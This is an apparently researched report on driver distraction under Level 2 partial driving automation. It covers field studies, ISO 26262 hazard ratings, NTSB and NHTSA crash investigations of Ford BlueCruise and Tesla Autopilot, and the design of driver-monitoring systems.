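Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously and then relaxed. Between the first and second fortnights, the odds of drivers doing a secondary task while using Pilot Assist rose 3.3-fold in group A and 4.4-fold in group B, though only the rise in group B was statistically significant. Drivers in group C spent nearly a third of their Pilot Assist time on secondary tasks from the start, and that share changed little.

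In the first two weeks, groups A and B did fewer secondary tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, so IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) oversimplifies when it sums up the results by saying that all three groups did more. In the last two weeks, group A did more secondary tasks overall with the system on, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Its drivers did handle their phones significantly more with the system on.

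#### Why one group was distracted from the start

Group C differed from the others in at least four ways. Its cars had received two software updates. One kept the lane centring active in places where it used to drop out, and the other made the hands-on-wheel reminders more insistent. The researchers had also recruited people who did more motorway driving for this group. In training, groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Group C also used Pilot Assist far more.

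Group B also had the improved lane centring and still began cautiously, so that update is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The change in training is worrying for anyone who sells these cars, because a salesperson's demonstration is probably more like group C's introduction than group A's. But the study cannot separate the effect of the training from the effects of the other changes.

Exposure could account for much of the difference. In the usable footage from the first two weeks, drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for an average of 10 minutes each and those in group B for 14 minutes, compared with two hours in group C. At that rate, the average driver in group C had as much experience after two days as one in group A after two weeks. Group C's drivers may also have started cautiously, but relaxed too early for a comparison of two-week periods to show it. Plotting each driver's first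 few hours of use would show whether they did.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner. It is the journal version of the same study, with the same 29 drivers and 2017 cars, so it is not separate evidence or evidence about newer systems.

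The rise in groups A and B is uncertain. Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use among ten people, or about nine minutes of secondary tasks, so one driver eating a long breakfast could change it noticeably. Reagan and colleagues also point out that some drivers used the system cautiously, judged it and then stopped using it. If cautious drivers stop and relaxed ones continue, the group's average distraction with the system on will rise even if no individual driver becomes more distracted.

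The percentages also don't measure how long drivers looked away from the road. Drivers in group C spent 9% of all their driving time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one, and a driver can hold a phone while watching the road.

Adaptive cruise control without lane centring had smaller and less consistent effects in the same cars. Throughout the month, Group A's drivers did fewer secondary tasks with it than when driving manually. This suggests that automating steering makes more difference than automating speed control, although drivers in groups A and B rarely used cruise control alone.

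### Did Autopilot drivers stay vigilant?

Glance studies come closer to measuring attention. Reagan and colleagues cite several field studies in which drivers with partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car, or held the wheel less. In one, Gaspar and Carney (2019) compared the gaze of ten drivers with the system on and off, but did not examine how their gaze changed over time.

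In 2021, Morando and colleagues at MIT found that Tesla drivers' glances away from the road were longer on average with Autopilot on, while glances at the mirrors and side windows were more common in manual driving. Because drivers changed where they looked as well as for how long, a study that counted every glance away from the road ahead as inattention would have missed part of the change. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 first-time Autopilot users, who increasingly looked away around the car's attention reminders over a month.

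In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues, another MIT team, had concluded more reassuringly that the drivers they studied maintained "functional vigilance". These drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, found 8,729 "tricky situations" that the driver might have to anticipate or respond to, and judged whether the driver had acted in time.

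Slashdot's *MIT Study* breaks down 8,682 of the situations. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of them and responded promptly in 4.5%, while the remaining 4.9% fell into another category. No driver responded slowly or missed the problem. If the cases were independent, the true rate of late or missed responses in situations like these was probably below one in 2,900.

That is strong evidence about situations like these, but the researchers found them by starting from moments when Autopilot was switched off. If a driver was reading a message while the car had trouble with roadworks but got through safely, Autopilot stayed on and the episode was not counted. The count of zero therefore leaves out many of the cases in which a driver noticed nothing. A fair test would have to sample difficult stretches of road regardless of what the driver did.

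Tricky situations were also common. Slashdot reports a total of 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot, so drivers met one at least once every 13 miles (21 km). Having to step in that often constantly reminds drivers to watch the road. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, people likewise caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. The Autopilot result may not carry over to a better system that needs help once a month, because its drivers would lack those reminders.

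The sample was too small to reveal much about rare failures. Suppose again that a critical failure occurs once per 20,000 km and that drivers look away 20% of the time. On average, 112,500 miles (181,000 km) of driving would then include about nine critical failures, about two of them while the driver was looking away. Even if the researchers captured every failure, there would be about a one in six chance that none happened while the driver was looking away.

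Finally, the drivers had volunteered to have cameras in their cars, so they may have been more careful or more interested in the technology than other owners. The abstract reasonably limits its conclusion to "drivers in this dataset".

Fridman's and Morando's results are compatible, because drivers can take longer looks away on an open road and still look up for the roadworks they expect. Neither study measured whether drivers look up when they expect nothing, which is what matters for a silent failure.

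### Larger samples and conflicting results

Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) analyzed two field studies in a report published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019). They found that drivers with previous experience of automation were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the system on as with it off. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), also at VTTI, combined four sets of field data. They found that drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, with the system active than with it available but off.

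Klauer and colleagues found that drivers experienced with Level 2 took less time over tasks on the centre console and instrument panel than drivers new to it. Someone who knows the menus can change a setting faster, so the risk of distraction may shift from the touchscreen to the phone as owners gain experience. An assessor who recorded only total distraction would miss this shift.

Some studies have found the opposite. In one, summarized in the US Department of Transportation's *Simulator Study Found That Drivers Directed More Attention to the Road Ahead* (2022), drivers watched the road more as they gained experience over four simulator sessions. They were using a form of cruise control that left them to steer, and having to steer may have kept their eyes on the road.

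The AAA Foundation also found that first-time users were more attentive at the start of a Salt Lake City study in which they commuted in one of five Level 2 models for six to eight weeks. Their increase in secondary tasks over that period resembles the rise in Volvo groups A and B. Automation had no effect on fatigue, contrary to the common assumption that supervising a car makes people tired.

Measurements of mental workload also conflict. Reagan and colleagues report that McDonnell and colleagues found no difference in workload between automated and manual driving when people first tried the system. After six weeks of practice, workload was higher with automation than without it, although on a simple motorway it had fallen since the first drive. If supervising a car takes effort, drivers may look away partly to rest. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental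 Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) also describe the findings in this field as mixed.

A much larger study could settle some of this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (June 2025) describes a project with VTTI that uses data from more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The researchers plan to compare drowsiness and secondary tasks when the system is active and when it is available but off. They will also examine whether drivers switch it on because they are getting sleepy or want to do something else. The description contains no findings, so it is not evidence that partial automation makes drivers drowsy.

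Eighteen months is long enough for drivers to form habits and for some rare events to happen. The foundation notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, in some cases with drivers who were fairly new to the car. Until there are results for current cars, a manufacturer would be wise to treat the Volvo percentages as a reason to study its own drivers rather than as an estimate for them.

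### Why drivers look away

A driver who reads a message on the motorway may be overconfident in her ability to respond, or may trust the car too much. She may instead be bored and not have thought about who would respond to a hazard. Or she may have looked at the empty road and correctly judged that the next two seconds were safe.

That last judgement can be right for every glance, yet the glances together can still pose a serious risk. At 120 km/h, a car covers 67 metres in two seconds. With one critical failure per 20,000 km, the chance of one during a given two-second glance is about one in 300,000, which most people would accept. But the driver in the earlier example, who looks away 20% of the time, takes about 60,000 such glances a year, so a failure coincides with one about once every five years. Telling her that she is overconfident would not address her mistake, which is that she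 doesn't add up the glances.

Interviews show that several of these reasons apply. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about how their use of driver assistance had changed. One switched on adaptive cruise control when tired, because "it will probably react a bit faster than I will". That driver trusted the car and doubted their own reactions, which is close to the opposite of overconfidence. The same driver once stopped at traffic lights and could not remember how. Others said cruise control made them lazy.

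Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios argue that trust grows with exposure and turns into over-reliance, which then reduces engagement and erodes skill. The accounts of the drivers they interviewed fit that sequence, but one interview per driver cannot establish the order of events. Many of the examples also concern parking cameras and warnings rather than Level 2 systems, and some participants had hardly used the assistance in their cars. The interviews therefore show what reasons drivers have, but not how common those reasons are among Level 2 drivers.

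A field study could better separate the reasons by showing drivers clips of their own long glances within a few days of the drive and asking them what would have happened if a stopped vehicle had appeared. The table lists what an assessor might expect in each case.

| Reason for looking away | Likely answer | Where long glances would be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | I would have looked up in time | Even where the driver knows the system is weak |
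| Overtrust | The car would have braked | Where the driver has never seen the system fail |
| Boredom | I had not thought about it | Late in long, monotonous stretches |
| Fair reading of low risk | I might have crashed, but it was very unlikely | On clear roads with a long view |

Drivers may rationalize looking away after the fact, so it is useful to compare their explanations with where they looked away. A driver who claims to have judged the road clear, but looks away for just as long in heavy traffic, was probably not judging the road at all.

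These answers don't show whether a driver would have looked up in time. To find out, the assessor could invite the same people to a forecast-and-surprise test after the field study. If the drivers who took the longest glances forecast responses as quick as everyone else's but then responded late, overconfidence would be the most likely explanation.

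## Finding where a design depends on a ready driver

Engineers can also overestimate how ready drivers are to respond. When they assess a car's safety, they predict how many drivers would cope if a function failed. The more drivers they expect to cope, the less they have to do to prevent the failure. If they assume the driver is alert but the real driver is reading a message, the car is less safe than they judged it to be. US investigators have found drivers looking elsewhere, or not responding to obvious hazards, in fatal crashes of partially automated cars since 2016.

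### How engineers rate the driver

ISO 26262 is the international standard for protecting people from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For each hazard that a fault could cause, engineers rate exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous), severity (how badly the hazard could hurt people) and controllability. The standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved", as quoted in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA.

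ISO 26262 has four controllability classes, each with a rough guide to how many drivers or other road users should be able to avoid harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the threshold for C2 as 90%.

| Class | Meaning | Share expected to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
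| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calculates it by adding the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is 6 or less, or any class is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL. Moving a hazard from C3 to C2 therefore lowers the ASIL by one level, and moving it from C3 to C1 lowers it by two.

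*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that without a driver to step in, a car's automation needs high ASILs, and engineers have to reanalyse older parts designed for lower ones. Meeting the higher levels costs money, so manufacturers have a financial reason to assume that drivers can step in. The evidence for that assumption may be weak. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from a car-industry supplier, calls controllability the critical factor in the rating but finds the standard unclear about how to build the evidence for it.

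The rating also depends on what kind of driver the engineers assume. *On the Application of ISO 26262* describes an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) says the class definitions assume an attentive driver. At Level 3 and above, engineers generally have to use C3 because the person may be unable to control the car. At Level 2, the driver is officially attentive, so engineers can give a more favourable rating even if drivers of that car often look away.

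### One fault, two drivers

Suppose a car is following a gentle motorway bend at 120 km/h when its lane centring loses power and switches off without warning, a failure that Becker and colleagues use as an example. If the wheels straighten at once, a car travelling at speed $v$ on a bend of radius $R$ will be off course after $t$ seconds by

$$y = \frac{(vt)^2}{2R}$$

On a bend with a radius of 2 km, a car whose side starts 0.8 metres from the line crosses it after 1.7 seconds. After 2.4 seconds the car has moved 1.6 metres sideways and could hit a car in the middle of the next lane.

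An alert driver can probably prevent this. Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, tested a similar failure for BMW on a motorway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty people drove hands-free in a car that appeared to steer itself, while a safety driver in the passenger seat made it drift towards the hard shoulder, once with a takeover request and once without. All 18 drivers whose videos the researchers could analyse steered back both times. They put their hands on the wheel and started steering between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds after the drift began. Even the slowest would have acted before the car in this example crossed the line.

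A driver who looks up from her phone three seconds after the failure finds the car 2.5 metres off course, well into the next lane. The table gives an illustrative hazard rating for each driver, assuming that people often drive at this speed (E4) and that a crash could kill someone (S3).

| Driver | Exposure | Severity | Controllability | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
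| Inattentive | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Becker and colleagues likewise rated hazards in Level 2 cars twice, once with the driver engaged and once without. They had read reports of drivers misusing these systems despite the warnings in the manual. They also cited research in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and other studies in which drivers took around ten seconds to refocus on the road. They assumed an engaged driver only for systems designed to keep the driver engaged, so a manufacturer that wants the lower ASIL would have to show that its car does this.

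Drivers are not always alert, so an engineer might average their chances of avoiding harm when alert and when not. Suppose that 99.5% of drivers avoid harm if they are watching the road when the fault occurs, but only 50% do if they are looking away. If drivers look away 5% of the time, about 97% of them avoid harm overall, which is C2 and gives ASIL C. If they look away 20% of the time, just under 90% avoid harm, which is C3 and gives ASIL D. The C1 rating holds only if drivers look away no more than about 1% of the time.

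Counting inattention under exposure instead of controllability would make little difference here, though the manufacturer could argue for it on the grounds that controllability should describe how hard a fault is to handle. The standard's guidance puts a situation that takes up 1% to 10% of driving time in E3 and anything more common in E4. An inattentive driver (C3) would then give ASIL C if drivers are inattentive 5% of the time and ASIL D if they are inattentive 20% of the time, the same ratings as before. With either method, the engineer needs to know how often drivers of this car look away, which only field data can show.

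The Phoenix test cannot provide that figure, because the safety drivers triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive. It is also too small to prove that nearly all drivers would cope, as is the test in which 17 Volvo employees steered around cones. Some of the Phoenix safety drivers helped stabilise the car after the driver had reacted strongly.

Some participants steered back quickly but said in interviews afterwards that the system was responsible for the driving, or that they did not have to watch the road all the time. Witt and colleagues think more experience may correct these beliefs, because only one regular user of partial automation was wrong about who was responsible. But knowing who is responsible does not keep a driver's eyes on the road, and in the field studies of Volvo drivers, distraction tended to increase with experience.

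### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not cover Ford's deliberate choice to have its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Shinde and colleagues explain that a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a function that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Many of the events a Level 2 driver has to catch are of this kind.

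Engineers who use ISO 21448 also have to consider foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have predicted, such as reading messages while the car steers. Forbidding this in the manual does not remove the hazard, so the engineers still have to work out what happens when drivers do it. After a decade of crash investigations and field studies, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it could not have predicted drivers looking away.

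An assessor can look for these hazards by listing the events the car will not handle and imagining that the driver does nothing for the first five seconds of each. For every event, the assessor should note when it becomes visible, what the driver must do and how much time is left. If someone would be hurt, the design depends on a ready driver for that event. The manufacturer then has to make the car handle the event, keep the car out of that situation, or show that drivers will be watching.

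### A checklist of features

The features in the table often mean that a design relies more heavily on the driver than it appears to.

| Feature | What the designer is assuming | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The car treats steering torque (a turning force on the wheel) as proof of attention | A driver who touches the wheel is watching the road | Whether a driver can satisfy the car while reading |
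| The system works outside its operational design domain | Drivers know the limits and respect them | Whether the car refuses to switch on where it should not be used |
| The system works at speeds beyond what automatic emergency braking can handle | The driver will brake in time | The highest speed at which the car stops for a stationary vehicle, by day and by night |
| The driver can switch off safety systems | Drivers will leave them on or watch more carefully without them | Whether partial automation still works when they are off |
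| The steering is so smooth that it hides the system's limits | Drivers will remember limits they never feel | Whether drivers look away more than with a less polished system |
| The name or advertising suggests self-driving | Drivers will believe the manual instead | What new owners think the car will do about a stopped vehicle |
| The system switches off when the driver is inattentive | The driver will take over straight away | What the car does if nobody responds |

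Speed is the easiest of these to check with numbers. A 2022 Mustang Mach-E will steer itself at up to 113 mph (182 km/h) as long as the driver's hands are on the wheel. A forthcoming US rule requires a car's emergency braking to avoid a stopped vehicle completely at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The NTSB calculated that if a car that could only just stop in time from 62 mph approached at 74 mph and started braking at the same point, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. By similar arithmetic, a car travelling at 113 mph would hit it at about 95 mph.

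A good emergency braking score also does not show that a design can do without a ready driver, because the tests may not cover higher speeds. The Mach-E did well in the tests of its time, but the fastest test of automatic braking for a stopped vehicle was at about 50 mph (80 km/h), far below the speeds in the two fatal crashes of 2024.

Smooth steering is harder to judge because buyers like it, yet it may make drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites research in which cars that yielded more easily to the driver's steering followed the lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. Drivers could feel that the steering was imperfect, which discouraged them from relying on it. Steering that yields more easily cannot help in a hands-free system, because it works only while the driver is holding the wheel.

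The last row of the table comes from Becker and colleagues' analysis. If the car switches off lane centring to make an inattentive driver steer, and the driver does not notice, nobody is steering. Designers should therefore treat switching off as a hazard in its own right, even if it seems safe, and decide what the car will do until someone takes over.

### Steering torque in Williston, a phone game in Mountain View

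In 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the journey. It used force on the steering wheel to measure driver engagement, and the car kept driving even though it detected that force for 25 seconds in total, about 1% of the time. NHTSA calculated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds before the crash.

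The design flaw was that the system could neither detect whether the driver was watching the road nor keep him involved. The 25 seconds of contact with the wheel do not show how long he was watching, because a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel, or touch the wheel without watching the road. The NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find a better way to detect whether drivers were engaged, and prevent drivers from using the systems outside the conditions they were designed for.

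Two years later, a driver in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot on. The NTSB calls this a clear example of intentional misuse. Calling it intentional may help to decide who is to blame, but the misuse was also clearly foreseeable, and a safety engineer has to plan for it because a driver with nothing to do will sometimes pick up a phone within reach.

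In each of its earlier Level 2 investigations, the NTSB found that a probable cause was driver inattention or distraction caused by overreliance on automation. In some of them, it inferred this from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. That failure shows that the driver was not ready, but not whether the driver trusted the automation too much or was overconfident in their own ability to respond.

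### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB has more evidence about the two Mach-E crashes because Ford's cars record more data. Both crashes happened at night with the car in hands-free mode. The response times in the table run from when the stopped vehicle first became visible to the last moment the driver could start braking and still stop in time. They assume hard braking at 8 metres per second squared.

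| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 70 mph (113 km/h) | 45 mph (72 km/h), in a work zone |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Distance at which the stopped vehicle could be seen | About 400 m | At least 160 m if no traffic was in the way |
| Time the driver had to respond | 9.8 s | 3.0 s |
| Braking or evasive steering by the driver | None | None |
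| Braking or evasive steering by the car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit motorway. A driver ahead of the Ford, who was controlling her own speed, changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. The Ford hit it, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He was following directions to a charging station and looked mostly at the navigation screen in the last five seconds before the crash.

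Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond, because overreliance on the automation had led to distraction. It listed the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors.

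About two weeks after the crash, the Ford's driver told the company that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". He had good reason to say this even if it was false. But if he believed it, he was probably judging his attention by whether he kept looking up rather than by whether he looked long enough to see anything. He would then have been overconfident in his own supervision as well as trusting the car, and the NTSB's term "overreliance" does not distinguish between the two.

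The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around them and crashed into the barriers further on. The Ford then hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. One was standing outside his car and the other was getting out. The Ford's radar and camera identified a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. That detection had the lowest of six confidence ratings, and emergency braking required the highest.

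The Ford's driver was facing the road but appeared to be holding a phone above the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre (the legal limit is 0.08), and tests also found cannabis. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and doing no more than 64 mph. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to respond because she was impaired and distracted. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed her speed as a contributing factor and blamed Ford for failing to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise.

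#### What Ford's design allowed

The NTSB criticised four features of BlueCruise in addition to its driver monitoring. Drivers could disable automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was on. Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the limit, was optional, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph (32 km/h). Hands-free driving stayed available in work zones with reduced speed limits, unless something else, such as a lane closure, interrupted it.

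Not all of these features contributed to the crashes. Neither driver had disabled emergency braking, so the finding about disabling it concerns a risk for other drivers. The San Antonio car was only about 5 mph over the limit, and a stricter speed control would have changed little because the cruise control would still not have responded to the Honda at 70 mph.

Speed mattered much more in Philadelphia. At 45 mph, the driver would have had about 6.7 seconds to respond instead of 3.0, and the car would have been outside the speed range in which its cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles. The NTSB concluded that the car's warning and emergency braking systems would also have been more likely to help. But requiring drivers to use the speed control would not have been enough to hold the car to 45 mph, because the 20 mph allowance would still have let it travel at 65 mph, leaving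 the driver about 3.7 seconds.

The NTSB recommended that Ford, in new cars, require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use and set speed allowances that suit the road and the system's capabilities. It also praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways and similar roads. That restriction does not rely on the driver's judgement, but it did not prevent either crash, because both happened on approved roads. An operational design domain based mainly on the type of road and its markings can still include events that the car cannot handle.

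### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

Two crashes can reveal weaknesses in a design, but not how common those weaknesses are. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups.

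| What happened | Crashes | Assumption about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | Drivers will notice what the car does not |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | Drivers will notice that the car has stopped steering |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 | Drivers will not use the system where grip is poor |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%), including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. An attentive driver would therefore have had time to react in most of these crashes.

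In 82% of the crashes where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. This figure doesn't measure how often Autopilot drivers miss a hazard, because drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and so never entered the data. NHTSA's counts don't give a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's cars mostly sent crash data only when a device such as an airbag had fired, which happens in a minority of crashes.

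The accidental switch-offs resemble the incident in England in which a driver turned off Autopilot with a small steering movement and didn't notice. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA studied 55 of the crashes that followed accidental switch-offs in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds. An obvious signal might have helped some of these drivers, but a car that kept helping to steer would have given them more time.

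NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering control, whereas the other systems tested paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much, while other makers used words such as "assist". NHTSA did not measure the effect of the name, so this part of its case is weaker than the crash analysis.

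NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely, which had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". At least 13 of those crashes were fatal. The drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged. Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

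### The makers' reply

Manufacturers can fairly say they tell drivers what to do. Ford writes in the Mach-E's manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." After the NTSB published its findings, Ford told CarPro that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes. Ford also promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters.

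The argument about alcohol is strongest for the Philadelphia crash, because a driver that drunk could easily have crashed an ordinary car. It does not excuse the Ford driver's inattention in San Antonio. Police found no sign that he had been drinking, and the person with a high blood alcohol level was in the car he hit. There were no defects, but that does not show that the design was safe. ISO 21448 exists because a car can work exactly as intended and still rely on a driver who is not watching.

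According to the NTSB, unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash or in its earlier Level 2 investigations. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles (18,000 km) and could explain how BlueCruise worked. The NTSB believes familiarity may itself lead drivers to disengage from driving, because they learn from experience that the car can manage certain situations. It considers designs that keep drivers involved a stronger remedy than instructions and warnings.

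The evidence for Philadelphia is weaker. The NTSB could not determine how much experience that driver had with the car, and it infers her reliance on BlueCruise partly from how she seems to have held her phone to avoid alerts. She might have learned to do that over months, or held it there by chance.

A driver can also be familiar with a system without knowing its limits. The San Antonio driver could have read the whole manual without learning that his cruise control would not respond to a stationary car when he was traveling at 75 mph, and he may never have discovered this in 11,000 miles of driving.

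## Setting up and testing driver monitoring

Both Mach-Es had a camera aimed at the driver's face, and both driver monitoring systems rated the driver as attentive throughout the five seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, the system's confidence in that rating was medium to high in San Antonio and high in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, the camera seems to have tracked the driver's eyes correctly, but the rule for judging him distracted was too lenient. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably looking at a phone, but her eyes pointed towards the road. An assessor therefore has to check what the sensors can detect separately from how the car uses that information.

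### Hands, head and eyes

A torque sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the steering wheel. Electric power steering already contains one, so carmakers can use it to check for hands on the wheel at little extra cost. But on a straight road, an attentive driver may hold the wheel without turning it, while a driver who is reading may pull on it with the weight of one arm. The check would misjudge both drivers. It also has to be slow, because a good driver may apply no torque for long periods. When BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel, its first visual alert for missing torque comes after 15 seconds, or 500 metres at 120 km/h.

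A touch sensor in the steering wheel rim usually measures the change in electrical capacitance when a hand touches it. It can detect a light grip, so it bothers attentive drivers less than a torque sensor does, although thick gloves may weaken the signal. But it only detects where the driver's hands are, and on the test track near Gothenburg, making drivers hold the wheel had no detectable effect on how many crashed.

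A camera comes closest to measuring attention. It usually works in infrared light so that it can film the driver's face at night. Software estimates which way the head is pointing and, if the eyes are visible, where they are looking. Head direction is easier to measure, but a driver can look down at a screen without moving their head. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, calls these eye movements "lizard" glances and head turns "owl" glances. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) covers both.

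The San Antonio crash shows why eye tracking matters. The car saved one picture of the driver, taken two seconds before impact, in which his head faces forward, turned slightly to the right. The gaze record shows that he was looking at the navigation screen at that moment. A system that tracked only his head would probably have classified him as watching the road.

Using several sensors together covers some of these gaps. Ford's BlueCruise checks both torque and gaze when it requires hands on the wheel, but only gaze in hands-free mode. The NTSB considers Ford's use of both an improvement on systems that check only torque.

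### Zones, timers and resets

The software uses the driver's gaze direction over time to determine whether to warn them. It first divides the driver's surroundings into zones. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the central screen, the instrument panel, the front side windows and the footwells, and only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. A timer then measures how long the driver has been looking elsewhere.

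Ford's system gives its first alert after the driver has looked away continuously for five seconds. The alert is a visual warning with a chime, but if the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. Some carmakers' systems also have a lockout, which prevents an inattentive driver from using the automation again for a set time or for the rest of the journey.

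A designer can use the hazard the driver has to deal with to work out how early the first alert must come. In the earlier example, where a stopped vehicle becomes visible at 200 metres, the driver has 3.9 seconds to start braking. If she looks away just as it appears, then takes half a second to look up after an alert and another second to reach the brake, the alert has to come within 2.4 seconds. If the system alerts her after she has looked away for three seconds, she would start braking about 0.6 seconds too late and hit the vehicle at more than 60 km/h. An alert after five seconds would come about a second after the last moment she could have braked in time to stop.

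A limit of 2.4 seconds would be strict but not unreasonable. NHTSA's guidelines for designing in-car screens recommend that no single look away from the road last more than two seconds, so a driver using a screen that follows them should rarely set off the alert. Some drivers would still find the alerts annoying. A designer who chooses a longer limit for that reason should record which hazards the monitoring can no longer protect against.

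The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the limit. Ford's timer normally returns to zero whenever the system detects that the driver has looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. In theory, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without getting an alert. Such an easy reset also makes the system vulnerable to errors. The San Antonio car stored gaze readings five times a second, so 0.2 seconds is a single reading in its record.

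The limit can also vary with the situation, but BlueCruise did not tighten its alert thresholds in the Philadelphia work zone, where the lanes were narrower and the speed limit lower. Subaru's DriverFocus, a camera system that also monitors drivers when they are steering for themselves, may warn a distracted driver sooner if the car detects an obstacle ahead (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025, *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*). The earlier warning would not help with obstacles the car fails to detect, which are the ones a Level 2 driver most needs to see.

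### San Antonio under different rules

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver spent four seconds looking at the screen, in looks of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each one he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. Each look at the road reset Ford's timer, so no alert sounded. The NTSB concluded that none of these looks was long enough for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard.

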